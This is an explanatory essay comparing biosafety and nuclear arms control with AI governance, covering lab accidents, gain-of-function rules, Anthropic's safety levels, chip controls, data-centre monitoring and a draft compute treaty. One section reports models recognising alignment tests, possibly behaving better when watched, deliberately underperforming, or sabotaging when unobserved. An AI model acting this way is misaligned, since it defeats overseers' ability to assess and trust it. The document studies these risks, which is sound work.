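Critics object that the people who wanted to do the experiments also wrote the rules. The organisers excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of humans from the agenda, although the Soviet Union was then starting to use genetic engineering in its secret weapons programme. Grace adds that judging the risks required knowledge of infectious disease and epidemiology that the participants probably lacked. A defender can reply that the narrow agenda allowed the conference to agree within four days, and that even with this agenda three eminent scientists, including James Watson, voted against the final document.

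Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried a more open process in 1976. Its city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel recommended allowing the work under slightly stricter rules than the NIH's. So wider participation doesn't have to block research, though it takes longer.

### How often containment fails

Nobody knows how many people catch infections in laboratories. Robert Pike collected 4,079 cases worldwide from 1930 to 1978, including 168 deaths. He could trace fewer than a fifth of the cases to a recognised accident. Karen Brandt Byers and Lynn Harding found 1,267 cases and 22 deaths in the literature of the following two decades. For 2000 to 2021, Stuart Blacksell and colleagues found 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes of a pathogen from a laboratory.

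The decline may reflect better practice, but all these counts include only infections that somebody chose to publish. No international body requires laboratories to report infections, and a laboratory that admits to one may lose funding or its reputation. Nobody knows how many people worked with each organism, so the counts cannot be converted into infection rates.

The American select agent rules do better on both points. Laboratories must report any release, including a spill or a needle prick inside the building. From 2004 to 2010 they reported 639 possible releases, which led to 11 infections and no deaths. About 10,000 people were approved to work with these agents, so the rate was roughly 1.6 infections per 10,000 workers a year.

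Average accident rates are a poor guide to the worst case, because a single escape can do more harm than all the ordinary accidents together. In 2004 two workers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, and the outbreak reached nine people, including one worker's mother, who died, before health officials stopped it. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and its exhaust air infected more than 10,000 people with brucellosis, a disease usually caught from livestock. An influenza strain that had disappeared in the 1950s returned in 1977 almost unchanged, probably from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and spread around the world. Whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident or with infected animals is still in dispute.

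### When the experiment creates the hazard

Graded containment is hardest to apply to research that makes a pathogen more dangerous than any the assessors have seen. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new property, such as the ability to spread more easily. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each announced that they had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets through the air. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but hardly ever spread from person to person. Supporters argued that the results would help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in the wild, while critics argued that an escape could start a pandemic.

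The two sides' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than a million. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, using infection rates in American high-containment laboratories, estimated that each laboratory-year of such work carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic. Fouchier replied that his laboratory's extra precautions made those rates irrelevant, and put the risk of an outbreak at less than one in 33 billion years. Too few accidents were on record to show which estimate was closer, so the same experiment could look reckless or safe depending on which one was used.

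US policy on gain-of-function research has changed repeatedly. The government stopped funding some of this research in 2014, resumed in 2017 with case-by-case review, and adopted a broader policy in 2024 that was due to take effect in May 2025. That month, President Trump instead ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to write new rules. The Department of Health and Human Services announced those rules in late July 2026, according to WBAP's *Trump Locks In Federal Funding Ban On Dangerous Gain-Of-Function Research* (2026).

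The new policy bans federal funding for seven kinds of research instead of requiring stricter containment for them. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article from Huxiu, gives the fullest account. The bans cover work that could make a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading the immune system, the revival of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus, and "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules. The policy seems to apply to all pathogens, not just those with pandemic potential, as earlier rules did. An independent board, rather than the funding agencies, will review doubtful projects, and violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

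Before they apply for funding, researchers must predict whether an experiment will produce something seriously harmful. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, told the article's reporters that the policy could be both too lax and too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall fears that it will discourage infectious disease research in general. There is some support for that worry in Huxiu, which reports that about half of the 40 projects the government had paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The pause also stopped some work on antibodies. A ban removes the need to choose a containment level, but officials still have to judge the hazard in advance.

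### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

AI developers face a similar problem, because they also set out to create new capabilities. Anthropic nevertheless modelled its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, loosely on the biosafety levels. AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Each came with required controls, and the company planned to define ASL-4 later.

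GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted comparable frameworks, which have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind uses "Critical Capability Levels" to trigger extra security and limits on deployment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do rather than how much compute went into it.

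Anthropic's AI safety levels (ASLs) have moved away from the biosafety levels that inspired them. From October 2024, "ASL" referred to a set of safeguards rather than a type of model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the levels describe only the protections already in place for existing models. For future capabilities, the company now considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and focuses instead on what a developer should be able to argue about the remaining risk.

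| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons | At least ASL-3 protections, including filters against dangerous requests and security controls | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
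| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | The same protections over a wider range of uses | The same argument, extended to well-funded teams |
| Enough autonomy and access for an AI system to commit sabotage that leads to a catastrophe | Public reports on capabilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the systems will not do so |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up research in key fields, above all AI itself | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, tests of the model's behaviour | Protection against state-backed attackers and malicious insiders, up to the chief executive |

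The middle column lists what Anthropic expects to do regardless of what its rivals do. The company says it cannot commit to following the right-hand column on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. But it promises to delay development or deployment where necessary if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk. In making the second promise, Anthropic acts like a player in the assurance game, who holds back as long as the others do.

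The retreat from the older commitment therefore has two causes. The first is that controls chosen years ahead may not suit a technology that changes quickly, which counts against the biosafety model. The second is competition, which does not count against the model because it would strain any set of commitments, however well they fitted the hazard. GovAI thinks it is better on balance to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments that a company will not follow in practice. A critic could answer that a biosafety level is useful precisely because a laboratory cannot lower it when a rival is careless.

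### A hazard that developers measure after training

Scientists knew how dangerous tuberculosis was long before anyone built a level 3 laboratory. An AI developer can estimate a model's capabilities from its predecessors but can't test them until it has trained the model, and by then somebody may already be able to steal the weights.

Anthropic's first policy tried to allow for this by testing models at intervals during training and leaving a sixfold buffer in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) between a model that passed and one that might be dangerous. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It had also found that its tests in one field were not designed to establish the buffer.

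Developers can still follow the biosafety rule of starting with stricter precautions when in doubt. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, but applied them in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out the need. Such doubt has since become common. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that confidently ruling out its threshold for AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. That September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could help make known weapons but could not replace the experts needed for new ones.

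Whether an AI developer has met the research threshold can be a close call. One way to meet it is for the pace of progress in AI capabilities to double, plausibly because of automated research. If capabilities would normally advance each year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in compute, doubling the pace means the equivalent of about an 81-fold increase (two years' progress, 9 × 9). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 in August. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated 1.97 from the private version of the same report and thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

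On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had released Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged, with some uncertainty, not to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall rate of progress. A forecast gives the company time to prepare, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, since Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

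On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Like the biologists' moratorium of 1974, the pause was voluntary. But the moratorium stopped experiments across the whole field, whereas the pause covers only one company's releases. Amodei still thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

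### Containing a model that people use

A biosafety level is meant to keep an organism inside a laboratory. AI companies sell access to their models, so most of their safeguards control how the models are used, and these can differ between users of the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. Biosafety offers a loose precedent, since tuberculosis requires different precautions in a hospital's diagnostic laboratory than in a laboratory that grows the bacterium.

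Most laboratory precautions protect against accidents, but AI safeguards also face people who deliberately try to defeat them. These people search for "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and share the ones that work, so a safeguard that worked last month may fail today. Anthropic acknowledges this when it declines to guarantee its protections against "continually adaptive attackers".

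A laboratory that decides an organism is too dangerous can usually destroy its stocks, but an AI company cannot recall weights that have been published or stolen. Escaped pathogens also copy themselves, so the two hazards differ more in how often people release them on purpose than in what happens after an escape. Laboratories do not send live Ebola virus to anyone who asks, but AI companies regularly publish the weights of capable models, and precautions have to be in place before they do.

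### Models that may recognise a test

Testing can also mislead in biology. The *E. coli* strain that most laboratories use has lived in culture since the 1920s and has largely lost the ability to settle in the human gut, so it is a poor guide to its wild relatives. But the strain does not behave differently when scientists are assessing its danger, whereas an AI model might behave well because it detects that it is being tested, and then behave differently in real use.

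Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. This does not show that the model behaved better as a result, because a model could consider the possibility and still act as it would have otherwise.

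Anthropic's own measurements come closer to showing how awareness of being tested affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes investigators using tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scoring each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness was connected to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that threshold in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether the awareness made the choices safer or less safe, or by how much, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the results.

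If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, the share of tests it detects affects how much testing can reveal. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the situations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as possible tests. If it classifies every test as real, testers who run 1,000 scenarios are almost certain to see some misbehaviour. If it classifies 960 of them as possible tests, only 40 are informative, and the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is 0.99^40, or about 67 percent. This is a deliberately bad case, and the published figures do not show that any current model behaves this way, but good test results alone cannot rule it out.

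The possibility that a model behaves differently when tested affects some thresholds more than others. Testers who want to know whether a model could help make a weapon can push it to do its best, and they would be misled only if it deliberately underperformed. Whether a model would sabotage its developers' work depends on what it does when it thinks nobody is checking, which a recognisable test cannot show. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists both dangers among the limits of its own assessment: models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and they may have stronger hidden abilities. Developers can make tests more realistic, read internal activity, monitor real use or bring in outside evaluators. The biosafety manual has no close counterpart to these measures, because people assessing an organism can assume that it is not trying to influence the result.

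### Grading the data instead

Graded levels may suit some inputs to AI better than they suit finished models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for the data that developers use to train biological AI models. More than 100 researchers had endorsed controls on such data at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar.

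The levels rank data by what a model could learn from it. Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers general patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 2 covers traits such as which species a virus can infect, in families that could cause animal pandemics. Level 3 covers traits such as transmissibility and severity, in families likely to infect humans. Level 4 covers data on variants that are more transmissible, more severe or better at evading immunity than known natural strains. Gain-of-function experiments produce this kind of data.

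Precautions get stricter at higher levels. Some are familiar from computer security, such as hardware keys and logs of who opened a file. For the most sensitive data, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment", where they run their code where the data is stored and take away only results that someone has checked. They could not export the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data.

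The scheme meets the assumptions of graded containment better than AI Safety Levels do. Officials can classify a dataset before anyone trains on it, and the scheme applies to new data, which has not yet spread. There is also some evidence that restricting data limits capability. Two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left certain viral data out of training. Evo 2 improved at such tasks after further training on viruses that infect humans, which suggests that the data matters but also that anyone who has it can undo the omission.

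Bloomfield and colleagues present the levels as hypotheses to test. They assume that a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does, not just its genetic sequence, to predict dangerous traits. Some models already use sequences alone to predict how well viral variants will thrive. If models learn to generalise well enough from sequence data, much of which is already public, restricting data at the higher levels would protect much less than the scheme assumes.

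## Concentrated and observable development

A regulator can apply hazard levels and compute thresholds only to developers it can find. How hard they are to find depends on how concentrated and how observable development is, two properties that writers on AI often conflate. Development is concentrated when few actors can do it, and observable when outsiders can see them doing it.

In the 1950s only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could test a nuclear bomb, so testing was concentrated, but some tests were easier to observe than others. A test in the open air spread radioactive debris that other countries collected with aircraft, while seismologists could not reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the air, under water and in space, and left underground tests legal.

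An activity can also be observable without being concentrated. The Montreal Protocol had ended legal production of CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, by 2010. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions were rising again, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China, where small factories were using the gas to make insulating foam. The authorities cracked down and emissions soon fell. The development of malicious software is neither concentrated nor observable. A skilled person can write it on a laptop, and outsiders usually learn of it when somebody uses it, so governments mostly punish its use.

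Concentration affects how many parties have to agree to a limit, and observability affects how easily they can check on each other.

### Why fissile material suited a control regime

Nuclear safeguards depend on the scarcity of bomb material and the size of the plants that make it. Uranium ore is fairly common, but only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapon designers want about 90 percent. The first large American enrichment plant filled a building half a mile long. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors can keep accounts of such quantities, and radioactive traces help them notice when the accounts are wrong.

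Uranium enrichment has become harder to observe, but it has stayed relatively concentrated. Centrifuges need far less space and electricity than the early enrichment plants did, and in 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a site for about 3,000 of them inside a mountain at Fordow. By then, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. But a state with stolen designs still faced years of difficult industrial work, and Libya had not got an enrichment plant running when it gave up its programme in 2003.

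The amount of material needed for a bomb has also stayed fairly stable. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US government has since said that 4 kilograms can be enough. That is a reduction of a third over several decades, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by two thirds every year, even according to the low estimates.

### Chips, factories and rented computers

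Chips are easier to control than uranium at the start of the supply chain. More than a dozen countries mine uranium, but one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, and that governments could halt production at a handful of known plants if they had to.

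The factories also make phone chips, but AI chips can be told apart by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It is much harder to tell what a chip does after it leaves the factory.

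China is trying to build its own supply chain, so far on a small scale. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia, the leading American designer, has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. For 2028, it projects 11 times as much memory and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Together, these estimates imply that Nvidia's output of computing power is roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and will be about 100 times in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds a similar gap but warns that exports to China could undo it. Three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

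An advantage of this size has not produced a matching lead in models. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026) compares the G7 countries and their partners with China layer by layer. It rates the G7 group as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, but at parity with China in AI models. If that rating is right, control over the scarce input has given much less control over the product than it did with uranium.

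One reason is that a laboratory can use chips it does not possess. Someone who rents chips abroad receives only data, whereas a country that pays a foreign plant to enrich uranium still has to ship the material, which inspectors can count at the border. Chinese laboratories used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in the Business Times, cites unnamed sources who said that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot would expect the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely.

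That forecast supports both sides of the argument about chip controls. Losing the chips would hurt Moonshot badly, so chips are a real constraint. But Moonshot would still release models. It might also turn to Chinese chips, which developers have avoided partly because the chips' software is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

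### What outsiders can see of a data centre

The largest data centres are about as easy to observe as anything in arms control. Hans Kristensen has spent more than twenty years at the Federation of American Scientists counting nuclear weapons from satellite images, budget documents and treaty data, and the Federation now also tracks large AI data centres by satellite. Epoch AI publishes estimates for individual sites, giving the electrical capacity of the computing hardware alone, excluding cooling, and the computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip.

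| Site | Power (megawatts) | Compute (H100-equivalents) | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

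The first four rows come from Epoch AI's list for November 2026. New Carlisle is the largest site on that list by power, and Colossus 2 is the largest by compute. Horinger, one of China's largest sites, has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows how much an outsider can learn about a site in a country that does not welcome inspectors. Analysts watched the land being cleared in October 2023. They ruled out one of the three zones as an AI site because it lacked the required cooling. They dated the start of operations at one building to June 2025 because a satellite image showed the coloured streaks that spinning fan blades leave. They dated the start at another to May 2026, partly from the cars parked outside. The estimate of how many chips the buildings hold relies on company disclosures and a reported occupancy rate as well as satellite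 images.

Such estimates are good enough to tell a giant site from a large one. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80 percent of its power figures should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Estimating compute from power adds a larger error unless the analyst knows which chips the site uses. Abilene gets about 2.6 times as much computing per megawatt as the Chinese site at Horinger. A Chinese cluster of a given capability is therefore easier to spot for now, because it needs more electricity.

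This advantage will shrink as chips improve. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power has doubled every ten months. If both trends continue, computing capacity per megawatt at the largest sites will double about every two years, and the electricity needed to run a hidden cluster of a given capacity will halve in the same time.

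Small sites are already hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts, enough to power 10,000 H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that satellites are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and may struggle to distinguish either from other industrial buildings. By September 2026 Epoch's database covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Not all of the rest is secret, because much of it is in sites below the database's usual minimum of about 100 megawatts. Intelligence agencies presumably know more than the database shows.

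Sales records can trace more chips than cameras can. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Even if only a tenth of those 3.4 million chips are untraceable, they would fill more than thirty clusters of 10,000 chips.

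### What they cannot see inside it

Making plutonium in a reactor leaves physical evidence. Chips, however, emit no radiation, and a data centre that has just trained a dangerous model looks the same as one that has been answering customers' questions. Power use gives a weak clue, because large training runs draw a lot of power for weeks. But Ansari notes that climate simulations and financial modelling can look similar in power data, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way.

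Outsiders often do not know who is using a data centre. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI concedes that it might analyse a data centre perfectly and still be "in the dark about who uses it". It is also hard to trace a finished model back to its hardware. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no evidence of what hardware was behind at least 40 percent of the leading models it examined.

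Frontier AI development is concentrated and partly observable. Outsiders can see where someone could train a very large model, but not whether anyone is doing so. Inspectors might be able to find out if governments gave them access.

The comparison fails most clearly once a model has been trained, because anyone who has the weights can copy them. Control over chips then limits only how many copies people can run and how fast.

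### How much depends on the large training run

Someone who wants a dangerous capability can train a model from scratch, run an existing one, adapt it with further training, or distil it, which means training another model on its answers. Only training from scratch requires a very large cluster.

Published weights make the other three easy. In mid-2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, many of them with open weights. The best open-weight models are now some months behind the best models on sale, and further behind those that leading laboratories have not released. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model in December 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's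 score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), but its predecessor had scored only 33 percent. The precaution therefore lowered the score by far less than ordinary progress between versions had raised it.

Distillation spreads capability even when the weights stay secret, because it requires only the model's answers. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek gave an early demonstration in January 2025. It trained an existing model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its much larger model R1. The smaller model then solved 73 percent of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics contest, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek trained the same starting model by trial and error instead.

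The distilled model also took little computation to train. Training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text. If the examples averaged 5,000 fragments and the model went through them twice, training took about 1.5 × 10^21 operations. The European threshold is several thousand times higher.

But someone had to build R1 before others could distill it. A distilled model rarely surpasses its teacher on all tasks, and running a model does not by itself make it more capable. Large training runs have mostly determined how far the frontier advances, while running, adapting and distilling models determine how many people soon have similar capabilities. Limiting large runs is therefore a sensible response to capabilities that nobody has yet, but a poor way to control those already in circulation.

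AI systems that do AI research complicate monitoring. If a model can discover cheaper ways to train its successors, running it also advances AI capabilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, but in August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for it to matter much. Their plan therefore concentrates on training, and they admit that controls on running models would have to be more invasive. Since then, Anthropic has told investors that it has met its own threshold for automated research. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* also says that training once dominated computing budgets, but that running models and day-to-day research now appear to account for a growing share. Inspectors under a treaty that started today would have to check much more than training runs.

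### The plan to gather AI chips into declared sites

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025 is meant to make AI development as observable as possible while it is still concentrated. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Article II defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Every covered cluster would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Scher and colleagues cite precedents from older regimes for most of the articles.

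| Article | Main rules | Precedents |
|---|---|---|
| IV, training | No training run above 10^24 operations, and no further training of existing models above 10^23. Inspectors must approve any run above 10^22. | The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons |
| V, consolidation | Within 120 days, governments register all covered clusters and bring them into declared sites. | START I, under which the superpowers exchanged missile locations and kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites |
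| VI, production | Officials follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. Production that they cannot track stops, and sales to countries outside the treaty are normally refused. | The INF Treaty's thirteen years of inspections at former missile factories |
| VII, use | Inspectors continuously check what the chips are doing. Chips that they cannot check stay switched off. | The IAEA's cameras and seals |
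| VIII, research | No research that would make general AI much cheaper to train, allow training outside monitored sites or improve AI chips. | The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made nuclear weapons data secret by default |

Article V would consolidate chips without nationalising them. Owners of large data centres could leave their chips where they are, while owners of small clusters would move theirs to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had seen them destroyed, since someone might repair them.

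The 16-chip threshold is based on how long training would take. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 operations, where approval becomes necessary, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. A hundred thousand H100s could reach 10^24 in under three hours. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore easily break the reporting rule but would need a long time to break the ban. The distillation run described above would take 16 chips about a day and need no approval, although the student model could learn only from existing models.

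*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that stop themselves after a set number of operations or when a licence expires. Such chips might not have to be gathered together. Scher and colleagues would welcome that, but they estimate that secure versions are two to five years away, and they do not trust today's chips to report accurately on their owners. Ansari allows up to four years for development and four more for the new chips to spread, by which time chip-making may be less concentrated. This delay is an argument for consolidating chips as a stopgap, though it assumes that governments would agree to the most intrusive option first.

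The precedents are also weaker support than the table might suggest. Scher and colleagues partly acknowledge this, writing that earlier agreements show that such rules are politically and practically possible, but not that they would work for AI. Even that possibility is doubtful for the full set of rules, because no government has accepted all of them at once for an industry on which much of its economy depends.

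### Power, secrecy and hidden clusters

Many critics would object first to the power the plan gives two governments. Under Article III, the United States and China initially make up the Executive Council, and each can veto decisions. Article VII allows for devices that would let the council switch off chips remotely. Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips from its members. The Indian or Brazilian government might reasonably see this as the NPT's division between haves and have-nots, with only two countries in the first group. Domestically, the same registers and Article IX's interviews of researchers would be useful to any ruler who wanted to control what people do with AI.

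Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good answer for readers who expect superintelligence soon. The safeguards matter more to readers who don't, since they would be accepting a definite concentration of power to avoid a speculative one. The draft mentions narrow authority, transparency and shared control, but its voting rules give other countries little control.

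Concentrating chips also makes them easier to destroy. The draft presents this as an advantage, because a government that expects others to disable its data centres has less reason to cheat. But the superpowers put missiles on mobile launchers so that an enemy could not find and hit them all. A government that regards its chips as a military asset has the same reason to scatter them.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies own clusters larger than 16 H100s, often for work unrelated to frontier AI, and may not tolerate foreign inspectors. Article VII therefore permits more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. This makes the treaty easier to sign, but a state that wanted to cheat would do so at the sites with lighter inspection. Scher and colleagues concede that other members may find the unequal treatment unfair.

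Finding hidden clusters is the hardest technical problem. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into preventing violations on monitored chips, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. As the amount of compute needed for a violation falls, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, yet it gets less attention than the monitoring of known sites in the eight proposals they compare. Even the last resort of cutting a site's power requires inspectors to have found the site.

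Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and that clusters of 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. In an appendix, they estimate that officials would register the largest clusters on the first day but clusters of 16 chips only in the second year, although Article V of the draft gives governments 120 days for all of them. They also estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025, and those chips have no honest sales records that officials could use to trace them.

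A cheat might also combine many small sites. A hundred clusters of 16 chips, working together without loss of speed, would reach 10^24 operations in about a week. In practice, slow connections would waste much of that capacity, but better methods of distributed training would reduce the waste, which is why Article VIII forbids research on them. The draft counts linked sites as a single cluster, but inspectors would have to discover the link. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that if thousands of consumer devices could train a dangerous model together, checks that focus on AI chips would no longer be enough.

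AI chips typically last only a few years, whereas plutonium remains usable for generations. If officials can keep new chips out of hidden sites, the secret stock will therefore shrink, and the first few years of the treaty will be the most dangerous. This holds only as long as the compute needed for a dangerous model does not fall faster than the chips wear out.

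## Verification: the methods and their record

Finding hidden chips is one part of verification, which means checking whether a party keeps to a stated rule. A full system has four steps: a state declares what it has and where, inspectors check that the declaration is correct, someone searches for anything the state left out, and someone judges whether any discrepancy is an honest mistake or a violation. Nuclear inspectors have long been good at checking declarations, and their worst failures came from missing what states had left out.

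A declaration helps verification even if it is false. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that a government that must list the missiles at every base has to invent a much more detailed lie than one that reports a single total. A visit to one base can then expose the lie.

### An inspection at a declared nuclear plant

The operator of a plant that makes reactor fuel keeps accounts of the nuclear material that enters, leaves and stays in each part of the plant, and the government passes them to the IAEA. Inspectors already have the floor plans and have checked them by walking through the building. They return every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a bomb, and they make some visits at random times.

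Once inside, inspectors count the containers, weigh them, measure their radiation and send samples to a laboratory. Suppose a plant has 1,000 full containers and a thief wants to steal as much material as ten of them hold. A quick, rough check of all 1,000 would catch the thief if he emptied ten containers, but might not if he took a tenth of the material from each of 100, so inspectors also measure a random sample precisely. A sample of 22 has a 90 percent chance of including at least one of those 100. Baker reports that the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

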